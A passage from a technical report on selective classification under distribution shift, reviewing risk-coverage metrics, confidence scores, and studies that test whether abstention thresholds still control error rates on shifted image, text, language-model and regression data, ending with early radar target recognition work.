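| Covariate shift with equal weights within fixed groups | Labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones, often in very large numbers | Selective risk at most $\lambda$, with probability $1-\delta$, or no certificate | At least $\omega$ whenever there is a certificate |
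| Covariate shift with bounded but otherwise unknown weights | No amount is always enough | No reliable certificate in the worst case, if there is also a floor | As for risk |
| Arbitrary new inputs, with labels from a fixed rule in a limited class | Labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones | Silent errors at most $\varepsilon$ as a share of all new inputs, with probability $1-\delta$ | None; only refusals on old inputs have a limit |
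| Conditional shift of unknown form | Labels from the new conditions | None without those labels | Measurable from unlabelled new inputs |

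## Benchmarks that redraw the risk-coverage curve on shifted data

Most benchmarks of selective classification under shift take labelled images from the new conditions, sort them by confidence score and plot a new risk-coverage curve. The risk at 80% coverage then comes from whatever threshold makes the classifier answer 80% of the new images, while a threshold set before the shift might now answer 95% of them, or 40%. The new curve therefore measures only how well the score ranks the images, not how a deployed threshold performs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their results as the "potential" of a score and leaving the choice of threshold to future work.

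### Summarizing a curve by its area

The usual summary is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages from 0 to 100%. A few confident errors can account for most of this area. In the table of ten vehicle patches, the ten risks average 27%, and 19 of those 27 points come from the bus that the classifier labelled a lorry with a score of 0.97. That error adds so much because it is one of only two answers at 20% coverage, one of three at 30%, and so on.

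In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub and colleagues proposed multiplying the risk by the coverage before averaging. The product is the share of all inputs that are silent errors, and its average is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The AUGRC for the ten patches is 16%, and the bus contributes 9 of those 16 percentage points.

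AUGRC has a simple formula. An error counts at every coverage high enough to include it, so its weight is the share of inputs that rank below it. Let $a$ be the accuracy over all inputs and $A$ the chance that a random correct prediction outranks a random wrong one. On average, a share $1-A$ of the correct predictions and half of the wrong ones rank below an error, so for a large sample

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-a)\left[a(1-A)+\frac{1-a}{2}\right]$$

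In the worked example with normally distributed scores, this gives 1.2% for both the validation data and case B, 6.2% for case A, 11.0% for case D and 15.0% for case C. Even a perfect ranking would leave 4.5 points of case A's 6.2%, because the classifier is wrong on 30% of inputs.

Two systems can have the same area but behave very differently. Suppose each labels 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly. The first system's 100 errors are spread evenly across its 460 lowest-scoring inputs. The second system has 20 errors among its 100 highest-scoring inputs and 80 among its 100 lowest.

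| System | AUGRC | AURC | Selective risk at 50% coverage | Selective risk at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Second | 2.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% |

If a threshold of 0.9 gives both systems 50% coverage, the first makes no errors and the second makes 20. At 90% coverage, the second is much safer. AURC ranks the first system higher because it weights confident errors more heavily, but the second is the better choice for an operator who needs 90% coverage.

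Both areas also shrink when the classifier becomes more accurate. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) found that this had misled researchers about several methods that add a special output for abstaining. Their good results came from better classifiers, and the special output was not the best score for deciding when to abstain. One remedy is to keep the classifier fixed and change only the score, as Liang and colleagues do. Another is to subtract the area of an ideal ranking with the same accuracy, which leaves the *excess area*. Dividing this by the excess area of a random ranking gives the *normalized area*, which is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one.

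### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot study the difference in accuracy, at each coverage, between an ideal ranking and a real one. The excess area is this gap averaged over all coverages. They propose an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

- Bayes noise: some accepted images are ambiguous, so even the best classifier would get some of them wrong.
- Approximation error: the classifier is worse than the best possible one on the accepted images.
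- Ranking error: the score accepts the wrong images.
- Statistical noise: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate.
- Slack: training stops short of the best solution, or the inputs shift.

The third term has an exact definition. Let $r(x)$ again be the probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is wrong. At a given coverage, let $\bar r_{\text{score}}$ be its average over the images that the score accepts, and $\bar r_{\text{best}}$ its average over the same number of images with the lowest $r(x)$. Then

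$$\text{ranking error}=\bar r_{\text{score}}-\bar r_{\text{best}}$$

However, the bound is false as printed. For two classes, the approximation term is the average difference between the probability that the classifier's answer is right and the probability of class 1. These are equal when the classifier answers "class 1", so the term is zero however wrong those answers are. Suppose a classifier calls every patch a van (class 1). Half the patches certainly show lorries, the other half are equally likely to show either, and the score ranks the certain lorries first. At 25% coverage every answer is wrong, while an ideal ranking would make no errors, so the gap is 100 percentage points. The noise and approximation terms are zero and the ranking error is 50 points, so the terms add up to only half the gap.

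A simpler split always holds:

$$\text{gap}=\big(\bar r_{\text{best}}-\text{ideal risk}\big)+\big(\bar r_{\text{score}}-\bar r_{\text{best}}\big)$$

Here the ideal risk is the selective risk of the ideal ranking. The first part is the risk that would remain with the best possible score, because no score can predict with certainty whether an ambiguous patch will be classified correctly. In the van example, each part is 50 points. A change in conditions can increase either part. Haze that makes vans and lorries look alike increases the first, and haze that makes the network confidently wrong increases the second. Listing shift as a separate source of error next to ranking is therefore misleading.

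The experiments support the broader claim that ambiguity and weak classifiers widen the gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the language model Gemma 3 had an excess area of 10.7 points with 4 billion parameters and 8.2 with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the excess area was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 on the "noisiest" quarter. That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of ambiguity. The split depended on how much people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter may include many clear questions that models get wrong.

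### The gap under three kinds of shift

Rabanser and Papernot then tested how the gap changes with conditions, first on two moons, an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them sideways and down, without changing the classifier. Each point kept its label, so a spot that held only one class in training could now hold the other. They call this covariate shift, but it is conditional shift by this report's definitions.

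The second test used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to small photographs at five levels of severity. Results were pooled across all 15 kinds at each level. The third test, the only one with a shift that nobody designed, used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images.

In all three, the shifted curves lay further below their ideal than the original curve did, and on CIFAR-10-C the gap grew with severity. Rabanser and Papernot published the curves without numerical areas, so the effect of a new hospital is hard to compare with that of, say, moderate blur.

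They conclude that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" under shift. This doesn't follow from the curves, which depend only on the order of the scores and would look the same if the network had become less confident about everything. A wider gap also doesn't prove that the ranking got worse. In case A above, the ranking measure stays at 92%, yet the gap at 77.3% coverage grows from 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, because lower accuracy means there are more errors to rank wrongly. To separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of worse ranking, one would also need the accuracy and the ranking measure at each severity.

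### Remedies that re-rank and remedies that recalibrate

Recalibration mostly keeps the order of the inputs, so it should do little to reduce the gap. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's thesis, illustrates this clearly with figures for a small network on StanfordCars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

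| Method | Calibration error | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 11.0% | 17.6 points |
| Temperature scaling | 2.5% | 17.7 points |
| Self-adaptive training | 5.8% | 16.6 points |
| Ensemble of five networks | 2.5% | 15.9 points |

Temperature scaling and the ensemble are equally well calibrated, but only the ensemble narrows the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples during training and adds an abstention class, also re-ranks the inputs and helps a little. For ResNet-18, a larger network, the ensemble reduced the excess area from 3.0 points to 2.2, while temperature scaling reduced it to 2.9. Part of the ensemble's benefit may come from higher accuracy, since case A shows that the gap also depends on the number of errors.

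Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives the same new score to all inputs whose scores fall in the same range, so the system has to choose among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it. They also advise against methods that rescale each class separately, which earlier work found to harm the ranking.

All of these comparisons used unshifted data, so they do not show whether an ensemble keeps its advantage in a new hospital. To handle such shifts, Rabanser and Papernot recommend importance weighting and adapting the network to the new inputs, but their experiments test neither.

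They do offer a useful diagnostic, which is to train a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal representation of each image. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the representation contains information that the confidence score doesn't use, and a better ranking is possible. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the second network gained a large advantage over the softmax response as training went on, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over the ensemble.

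### A trained calibrator for new domains

The use of a second model to cope with shifted data goes back at least to *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), by Kamath, Jia and Liang. They took a model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its softmax probabilities were a poor guide to when it should abstain.

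Kamath and colleagues trained a *calibrator*, a second model that predicts whether the first one's answer is wrong. It re-ranks the answers rather than just rescaling their scores. Its training data included questions from outside SQuAD, but from a different source than the test questions. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56% of questions with the calibrator and 48% with the softmax probabilities. These figures come from a much older generation of language models and are more dated than the general finding that seeing a model fail in one new domain can help predict its failures in another.

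### Margin scores

Liang and colleagues recommend using the difference between the two largest logits as the score, which they call the *confidence margin*. It works with any trained classifier without further training. Their *geometric margin* first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer. The result, $d_j=z_j/\lVert w_j\rVert$, is the signed distance from the image's representation to the plane for class $j$, and the score is the difference between the two largest distances.

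A small simulation shows how margins differ from softmax scores. Four classes form round clouds of points, one in each quadrant, and the classifier picks the quadrant. With the logit scaling that Liang and colleagues used, the softmax response mainly rejects points near the centre, where all four classes meet. The margin rejects points near any boundary, including those far from the centre that lie between two classes. If a modest disturbance then moves every point, most of the new errors are still close to a boundary, and the margin still rejects them. With a disturbance four times as large, the classes mix thoroughly and the margin loses its advantage at high coverage.

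The main test used EVA, an image classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Liang and colleagues combined the 50,000 ordinary validation images with 950,000 corrupted versions, 17,256 images from classes outside ImageNet, or both. The table gives the average selective risk over coverages up to 10%, then over all coverages. The last two scores were originally used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to known images, and energy is a smoothed version of the largest logit.

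| Score | Ordinary images | With corrupted images | With unknown classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 0.16%; 2.39% | 0.24%; 4.77% | 1.04%; 11.7% | 0.34%; 5.43% |
| Geometric margin | 0.27%; 2.43% | 0.37%; 4.78% | 1.20%; 11.6% | 0.48%; 5.43% |
| Softmax response | 3.20%; 3.38% | 4.52%; 5.93% | 13.1%; 12.6% | 5.21%; 6.56% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99%; 4.58% | 1.22%; 6.78% | 1.18%; 10.8% | 1.24%; 7.16% |
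| Energy | 8.13%; 6.90% | 12.8%; 11.1% | 27.3%; 18.1% | 14.1%; 11.8% |

The margins are far better at low coverage. With unknown classes present, the risk of most other scores rose almost to the error rate over all images as coverage approached zero. EVA thus gave some of its highest softmax scores to images it could not label correctly.

The margins' advantage also appears on ordinary images. There, the confidence margin already had a twentieth of the softmax response's risk at low coverage, and over all coverages its lead was about one percentage point with or without a shift. The margins seem to correct a general flaw in how EVA's softmax scores rank images. That correction is useful, but it makes the last columns weaker evidence of robustness to shift than they appear.

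The advantage also disappeared on two datasets with natural shifts. In iWildCam, a set of wild animal photographs, the mixed test set adds 42,791 images from new camera locations to 8,154 from familiar ones. The area was 10.0% for the confidence margin and 10.1% for the softmax response, and at low coverage the softmax response was better, at 1.38% against 1.84%. The margin's area on familiar locations alone was 10.2%, so adding the new ones hardly changed it. On Amazon product reviews by new customers, the area was 14.2% for the margin and 14.0% for the softmax response.

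Liang and colleagues also compared their scores with the trained score from SelectiveNet, the network trained to abstain, using SelectiveNet's classifier for every score. On CIFAR-10, the confidence margin did about as well as SelectiveNet's trained score and better than the softmax response. On ImageNet, the margins and the softmax response all beat the trained score.

### Likelihood-ratio scores

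Heng and Soh designed scores to approximate the ideal ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, which compares how common an image is among correct predictions and among wrong ones. Ordinary distance scores measure only how close an image lies to the training data. Heng and Soh instead compare its distance to the labelled training images the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong.

One version uses nearest neighbours. Let $u_i$ be the distance from the new image's representation to its $i$-th nearest neighbour among the correct predictions, and $v_i$ the same distance for wrong ones. The score is

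$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log u_i$$

The score is high when correct predictions are near and wrong ones are far. A standard density estimate connects it to the ideal ratio. In $d$ dimensions, a group's density near $x$ is roughly proportional to one over the $d$-th power of the distance from $x$ to the group's $k$-th nearest member. If that distance is $u_k$ for correct predictions and $v_k$ for wrong ones, $\log(p_c/p_w)$ is about $d(\log v_k-\log u_k)$ plus a constant. The second version instead fits Gaussian distributions to the two groups.

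Heng and Soh also add the confidence margin to each score, weighted so that neither part dominates. They tested the scores on EVA and on CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. The test sets combined ImageNet with variants such as corrupted images, sketches, paintings and photographs of objects in unusual positions. The table gives some of the areas, in per cent.

| Score | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, with corrupted | CLIP, with sketches | EVA, ordinary | EVA, with corrupted | EVA, with sketches |
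|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 9.08 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 3.32 | 6.41 | 8.15 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 10.5 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 4.00 | 6.77 | 7.15 |
| Confidence margin | 4.83 | 12.6 | 6.84 | 2.33 | 5.50 | 5.90 |
| Neighbour ratio | 4.60 | 12.1 | 7.55 | 2.60 | 5.74 | 5.91 |
| Neighbour ratio plus margin | 3.98 | 11.3 | 6.13 | 2.31 | 5.38 | 5.63 |
| Gaussian ratio plus margin | 4.13 | 11.1 | 6.27 | 2.26 | 5.12 | 5.45 |

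Comparing the two groups is clearly better than measuring a single distance. For CLIP, it cut the average normalized area across all seven test sets from 0.474 to 0.225. But the simple margin is close behind the best combinations, at 0.200 against 0.163 for the neighbour ratio plus margin. Energy averaged 1.15, worse than a random ranking. The EVA results agree well with those of Liang and colleagues, whose areas on ordinary images were 3.38% for the softmax response and 2.39% for the margin.

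Heng and Soh call their scores "optimal", but the proofs need assumptions that real networks do not meet, and the results show that at least some of the scores are not optimal. If the margin and the neighbour ratio both ranked images in the ideal order, their sum would give the same order and the same area. The sum does better because each score contains information that the other lacks.

The combined scores gained less on text. For a language model that rates Amazon reviews, the best combination had an area of 13.6% on the mixed test set, compared with 13.9% for the softmax response and 14.1% for the margin.

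The new scores also require labelled images, although not many. For CLIP on ordinary images, the neighbour ratio plus margin had an area of 3.98% with all of ImageNet's labelled training images, 4.58% with 1% of them, and 4.81% with 0.1%, or about one image per class. The last figure is practically the same as for the margin alone. The Gaussian version needs more data, and its area was 10.5% with 1% of the images. All these labels come from the original conditions, so the scores can detect a new error only if it resembles errors made under those conditions.

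### Using a redrawn curve in practice

These benchmarks are most useful for ruling systems out. If the new curve stays above the operator's risk cap at every acceptable coverage, no threshold will work, and the operator needs a better score or a better classifier. If the curve falls below the cap, a suitable threshold exists for those test images, but finding it required their labels. The benchmark does not show whether the old threshold is close to it.

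An operator can also use the curves to choose between confidence scores for a fixed classifier, ideally by comparing risks near the intended coverage. The choice should not rest on results for another network, since the margin score halves the area under CLIP's curve on ordinary images but does slightly worse than the softmax response on Amazon reviews.

The mixture of test images needs as much attention as the score. Corrupted images make up 95% of one test set used by Liang and colleagues. Images of unknown classes make up 26% of another, but only 1.7% of the full mixture. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a classifier answers 80% of ordinary images with a 2% risk and 60% of corrupted images with a 10% risk. If 95% of the images are corrupted, its selective risk is 9.5%. If 5% are, it is 2.3%. If researchers reported coverage and risk separately for each kind of image at the same few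 thresholds, operators could calculate both for their own mixture.

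## Experiments that keep the old threshold on shifted data

Operators without labels from the new conditions usually keep their old threshold. Five studies report coverage, selective risk or both on shifted data with the old threshold in place. They cover video questions, text classification, long written answers and two kinds of regression.

### Fewer video frames

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* provides the cleanest test because it keeps the questions the same and changes only the evidence. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first answered using 15 to 18 frames of each video and gave its confidence in each answer. The system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.71. The model then answered the same questions using six frames. The last three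 rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Silent errors among 300 questions | 18 | 15 |
| Correct predictions that pass | 77% | 69% |
| Wrong predictions that pass | 26% | 19% |

With fewer frames, the odds of error before abstention rose by about a fifth. But the pass rate fell by a larger proportion for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the ratio of the wrong-answer pass rate to the correct-answer pass rate dropped by about a fifth. The two changes nearly cancelled, and selective risk hardly moved. The missing frames instead increased refusals, by 30 for every 300 questions.

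The paper draws the harsher conclusion that control over errors does not survive the shift, because average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 after the model lost two thirds of its frames. However, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, so six frames were evidently enough for most of the questions, and confidence that dropped by two thirds would have been far too low. The old threshold still worked for an operator with a 10% risk cap but failed for one with a 60% coverage floor.

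The steady total also hides a change in one type of question:

| Questions about | Answers accepted, 18 then 6 frames | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 57, 40 | 3, 1 | 5.3%, 2.5% |
| Order of events | 53, 40 | 9, 3 | 17.0%, 7.5% |
| Description | 81, 81 | 6, 11 | 7.4%, 13.6% |

Descriptive questions matched case D, where coverage stays the same and risk rises. A system that received only such questions would have shown no change in its abstention rate while its silent errors nearly doubled, from six to eleven. These counts are small, though, and even if all six original errors remained and the other five were new, a paired test would give a $p$-value of 0.06.

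The choice of score also mattered. The study used a separate prompt to measure the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option letter. With six frames, the share of questions scoring at least 0.9 rose slightly, from 61% to 63%, so with a threshold of 0.9 the model would have abstained on fewer questions. Accuracy with this prompt fell only from 82.4% to 81.3%, so the lack of a drop in confidence is mostly reasonable. It is harder to justify when the model saw only the first half of each video, because accuracy fell to 77.3% while the median probability fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

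### Certified thresholds on nine text shifts

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds certified before the shift. They studied decision models, which are language models that assign a probability to each option in a fixed list, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no reading questions and school science. They then chose thresholds using Learn then Test, with a 10% risk target and a 10% failure probability, and kept them for nine shifted test sets. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model.

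One score was the largest probability. The other, a learned score, came from a logistic regression that predicts errors from the largest probability, its lead over the second largest, the spread of all the probabilities and the number of options. The calibration data came from the original tasks and, for most rules, also from two other tasks that represented future shifts. Each cell below gives average coverage on the shifted data, average selective risk and the number of tests in which risk exceeded 10%.

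| Score | Calibration data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | Original and stand-in tasks together | 43.4%; 16.0%; 15 | 55.5%; 7.7%; 5 |
| Learned | Original and stand-in tasks together | 37.9%; 6.4%; 5 | 55.8%; 4.8%; 3 |
| Learned | Original tasks only | 35.4%; 5.3%; 4 | 61.2%; 6.6%; 6 |
| Learned | Each separately, keeping the stricter threshold | 35.0%; 5.2%; 3 | 52.0%; 3.6%; 2 |
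| Conformal set with a single label | Original and stand-in tasks together | 53.6%; 24.5%; 14 | 73.8%; 12.1%; 9 |

The first two rows show why a redrawn curve cannot show whether a threshold transfers. On the smaller model, the two scores have almost the same area under the risk-coverage curve, 22.9% and 22.8%. On the larger model, the largest probability is slightly better, at 9.0% against 9.6%. Yet with the same method of certification, the largest probability broke the target three times as often as the other score on the smaller model. The scores rank inputs about equally well within each test set, but a fixed cut-off on the largest probability falls at very different points on the nine curves. Saeed and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks have very different numbers of options.

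The learned score was sometimes less safe than the largest probability. On Phi-4-mini, a model from another family that the researchers did not fine-tune, the learned score exceeded the target on two of the nine test sets, while the largest probability stayed within it on all nine. The fourth rule in the table needs a new test, because the researchers found it while analysing these results. Applying a stricter threshold to inputs that looked unfamiliar, which was part of the original design, made almost no difference.

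Results differ sharply between shifts, which the averages don't show. The next table gives coverage and risk for the learned score with the combined calibration data, in simulated streams from the first training run. The accuracies, and the coverage on the original tasks, are averages over three runs.

| Test data | Smaller model: accuracy | Coverage | Risk | Larger model: accuracy | Coverage | Risk |
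|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 79% | 59% | – | 91% | 89% | – |
| Bank requests, 77 options | 19% | 0% | – | 56% | 0% | – |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 38% | 0% | – | 60% | 0% | – |
| MMLU knowledge questions | 47% | 18% | 27.3% | 71% | 67% | 16.0% |
| Requests that may fit no listed intent | 72% | 14% | 7.2% | 86% | 0% | – |
| News, classes imbalanced 10 to 1 | 90% | 87% | 5.4% | 91% | 93% | 6.1% |
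| News, classes imbalanced 100 to 1 | 89% | 89% | 7.1% | 87% | 94% | 8.6% |
| Options reordered | 77% | 61% | 9.7% | 90% | 91% | 5.6% |
| Options reworded | 78% | 63% | 10.3% | 90% | 91% | 7.2% |
| Near-duplicate option added | 69% | 53% | 6.5% | 89% | 80% | 3.8% |

Refusal rates did not match task difficulty. The larger model answered two thirds of the MMLU questions, although its error rate across all of them was 29%, and refused every request in the fourth shifted set, where it would have been right 86% of the time. The three sets it refused entirely have long option lists (16, 20 and 77 options). The learned score uses the number of options, and the calibration tasks had only a handful, so the score probably extended a pattern from short lists, that more options mean more errors, far beyond the data that supported it. The smaller model was right to refuse the bank requests and tweets,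 because even its most confident 5% of answers there were wrong between 30% and 60% of the time.

Complete refusal also makes the summary figures misleadingly low, because they count it as zero risk. In the first run of the larger model, the average risk was about 5% over all nine sets, but about 8% over the six sets where the model gave any answers.

With thresholds certified on the original tasks alone at a 5% error target, the system answered none of the shifted inputs on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger. In five of the six runs it also abstained on every original input, so the shift did not cause those abstentions. Certification used only 400 calibration inputs, and in four runs no candidate threshold had few enough errors to pass. In a fifth, the strictest candidate failed and ended the test sequence, although a later one would have passed. Adding the two stand-in tasks raised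 average coverage to 20% on the smaller model and 51% on the larger, but error exceeded the target in four and seven tests, respectively.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some questions, so every answer was wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model refused 36% of these questions and the larger one only 17%. In the first run, the smaller model refused 33% of them, less than the 39% it refused after the options were only reordered. The remaining options contained no signal that the score could use to detect that the correct one was missing.

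### From general questions to biographies

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so refusing all of it because of one doubtful date is wasteful. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) instead splits each answer into single claims and replaces the doubtful ones with vaguer versions. "Opened in May 1931" might become "opened in the 1930s", and the system drops a claim only if no vaguer version passes the confidence threshold. Coverage here is the share of the original information that remains, and risk is the share of claims without support in Wikipedia.

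In one experiment, thresholds chosen on LongFact, a set of questions from 38 subjects, were kept for FactScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. Averaged over five language models, risk on the biographies roughly matched the target, especially when the target was low, though control was worse than on LongFact. This is encouraging because the biographies were much harder. Over the coverages compared, the area under the curve averaged 38.5% on FactScore and 22.1% on LongFact.

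However, an average over five models is weak evidence about any one of them. GPT-5.2 had an area of 7.5% on the biographies, while in a test on ten biographies with a threshold of 80%, 64% of gpt-oss-20b's claims were still wrong after it lost almost two thirds of its information. The average can match the target even when individual models are far above or below it. Goren and colleagues also report the transferred risk without saying how much information the old thresholds preserved, so the result covers the error rate but not the abstention rate. Their guarantee for unshifted data assumes that claims are exchangeable, which is doubtful when many of them come from the same answer.

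### Image regression with a frozen threshold

A regression model predicts a number, often with an interval that should contain the true value. Counting an answer as an error when the true value lies outside the interval makes the model comparable to a classifier. Selective risk is then one minus the interval coverage among answered inputs.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks on small images and adjusted their 90% intervals on validation data, for a target risk of 10%. They also set an abstention threshold at the 95th percentile of the validation images' uncertainty, so coverage before the shift was 95%. The most effective uncertainty measure was a density score, which is low when few training images have a similar internal representation. Two of their results show how differently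 such a threshold can turn out:

| Task | Coverage before | Coverage after | Risk after, answering everything | Risk after, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells in synthetic images | 95% | 54% | 46% | 11% |
| Measuring heart volume in ultrasound images | 95% | 71% | 27% | 25% |

In the first task, the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. The training range covered about half of the test range, and the system answered about half of the images, with a risk close to the target. In the second task, the network was trained on images of hearts at the end of a contraction and then had to measure hearts just before a contraction, when they hold more blood. The system refused 29% of the images, but this barely lowered the risk. The published figures imply that intervals for the refused images would have missed the true value about 32% of the time,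 compared with 25% for the accepted ones.

The benchmark includes two shifts in overhead images. In one, networks estimated household wealth from satellite images of African countries that were not in the training data. Five common methods without abstention missed the true value somewhat more often than the intended 10% of the time, but at most 18%. In the other, networks trained on two dense American cities estimated the area covered by buildings in aerial images of a more rural part of Europe, and even the best of the five methods missed about 19% of the true values. Abstaining with the density score reduced risk slightly on all six real datasets. The score had worked almost perfectly on synthetic images, and Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why it helped so little on real ones. They suggest that real images may need better models of what is familiar.

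### Refusing almost everything

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target risk of 5%. Under the "hard" shifts, models predicted the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, or a power plant's output on days hotter than any in the training data. The 11 methods that always answer had average risks of 25% to 60%. The twelfth, weighted conformal prediction, had a risk near 5% on the points it answered, but it refused to answer 85% of all points.

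The method estimates importance weights from the unlabelled new inputs, so its threshold for abstaining is not frozen. It builds an interval wide enough to account for 95% of the total weight of the calibration points and the new input together. If the new input alone holds more than 5% of that total, no finite interval is wide enough, so the method abstains. The concrete data left 105 calibration points. If their average weight is 1, the method abstains on any new input with a weight above about 5.5. It abstained just as often with exact weights, so the abstentions came from a shortage of relevant calibration points rather than poor weight estimates.

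The method refused 98% of inputs on the five of seven hard shifts that took the models beyond the range of their training data. The overall average implies that it refused only about half on the other two, which were conditional shifts. One of these was the change from autumn to the first winter in data from a low-cost air-quality sensor. Almost all the winter readings fell within the earlier range, so little in the inputs showed that the same reading now meant a different level of pollution.

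Refusing most inputs did not guarantee that the remaining answers were good. On the concrete data, a third of the intervals the method gave missed the true strength. If the method also refused 98% of inputs on this data, that figure comes from about six answers per run.

### Which inputs the system refused

Comparing the error rate on refused inputs with the rate on answered inputs shows whether the old threshold caught the errors that a shift added. If refusals were random, the two rates would be the same. The calculations below combine the published figures and leave out the few video questions with no valid answer.

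| Shift | Refused | Error rate on all inputs | Error rate among refused | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell counts | 46% | 46% | 87% | 11% |
| Larger heart volumes | 29% | 27% | 32% | 25% |
| Six video frames, all questions | 45% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| Six video frames, descriptive questions | 18% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| MMLU, larger Qwen3 model | 34% | 29% | 54% | 16% |
| Requests that may fit no listed intent, same model | 100% | 14% | 14% | – |
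| Correct option removed, same model | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Refusals rose most when the new inputs differed visibly from the old ones in a property that the score measures, such as the density of similar training images or the number of options. The extra refusals helped when that property also predicted errors, which it did for cell counts but hardly did for the heart images. For the requests in the sixth row, they withheld 86 correct answers for every 14 errors avoided.

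Silent errors were most common when the inputs still looked ordinary. MMLU questions have four options, like many of the calibration questions, but require knowledge that the models often lack. Questions with the correct option removed look even more familiar.

None of the five studies applies an old threshold to an image classifier in new weather or with a new camera. The experiment on the smoke classifier confused by cloud comes closest, but it did not fix a threshold and count the classifier's answers. The overhead-image results come from regression with networks that were already modest in 2023, so they do not show how many of a current classifier's errors would pass the threshold.

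### What small test sets can establish

Every input counts toward coverage, so the test sets are large enough to show big changes in it. Risk is harder to measure because only the answered inputs count, and few of them are wrong. With six video frames, 15 errors in 161 answers give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. If the true risk were exactly 10%, a sample of this size would contain 15 or fewer errors about 45% of the time. The study therefore shows that risk did not rise sharply, but it does not establish that risk stayed below 10%.

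A study needs nearly 700 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error rate from 10% to 15%, if the two sets of inputs are independent. The video study had 191 and 161, but it used the same questions in both conditions, which makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

The 27 tests in SHIFT-JEV also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The three training runs use the same test questions, so a threshold that fails on MMLU in every run counts as three failures but reveals one weakness. The count doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones either. On reworded options, the smaller model got ten of about 98 answers wrong in the first run, and one fewer error would have brought it within the target. On MMLU, by contrast, about 25 of 91 answers were wrong, while a 10% risk would have produced about nine, and that difference is far too large to blame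 on chance.

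## Radar target recognition outside its nominal conditions

*Automatic target recognition* software labels vehicles in radar images, and a wrong label can lead a crew to fire on a friendly vehicle or ignore a hostile one. Between 2005 and 2009, years before the civilian experiments with fixed thresholds, a group at the US Air Force Institute of Technology built systems that could decline to label a vehicle and tested them at a viewing angle outside their training data. The classifiers were much weaker than today's, so their error rates are only of historical interest. How the group set its thresholds for the new angle still matters, because it determines what the results can show about threshold transfer.

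### Two reasons not to name a target

Mark Friend's dissertation, *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, distinguishes two kinds of refusal. The classifier gives a *non-declaration* (ambiguity rejection) when a vehicle resembles more than one known type, and an *out-of-library* label (novelty rejection) when it resembles none of them. Friend wanted both to work in *extended operating conditions*, which the classifier wasn't designed for, such as a steeper viewing angle or a modified version of a vehicle.

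Friend's out-of-library rule measures how far a vehicle's features $x$ lie from the average $\mu$ for a known type. The squared Mahalanobis distance allows for the spread and correlation of the features, given by the matrix $\Sigma$:

$$r^2=(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

According to Turnbaugh (2009), *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, Friend usually set the limit for each type at the largest distance of any training example that the classifier labelled correctly. A vehicle beyond the limit gets an out-of-library label. Under one of Friend's rules for non-declarations, the classifier abstains if the entropy exceeds a limit taken from the training data. Entropy is high when several types are about equally likely.

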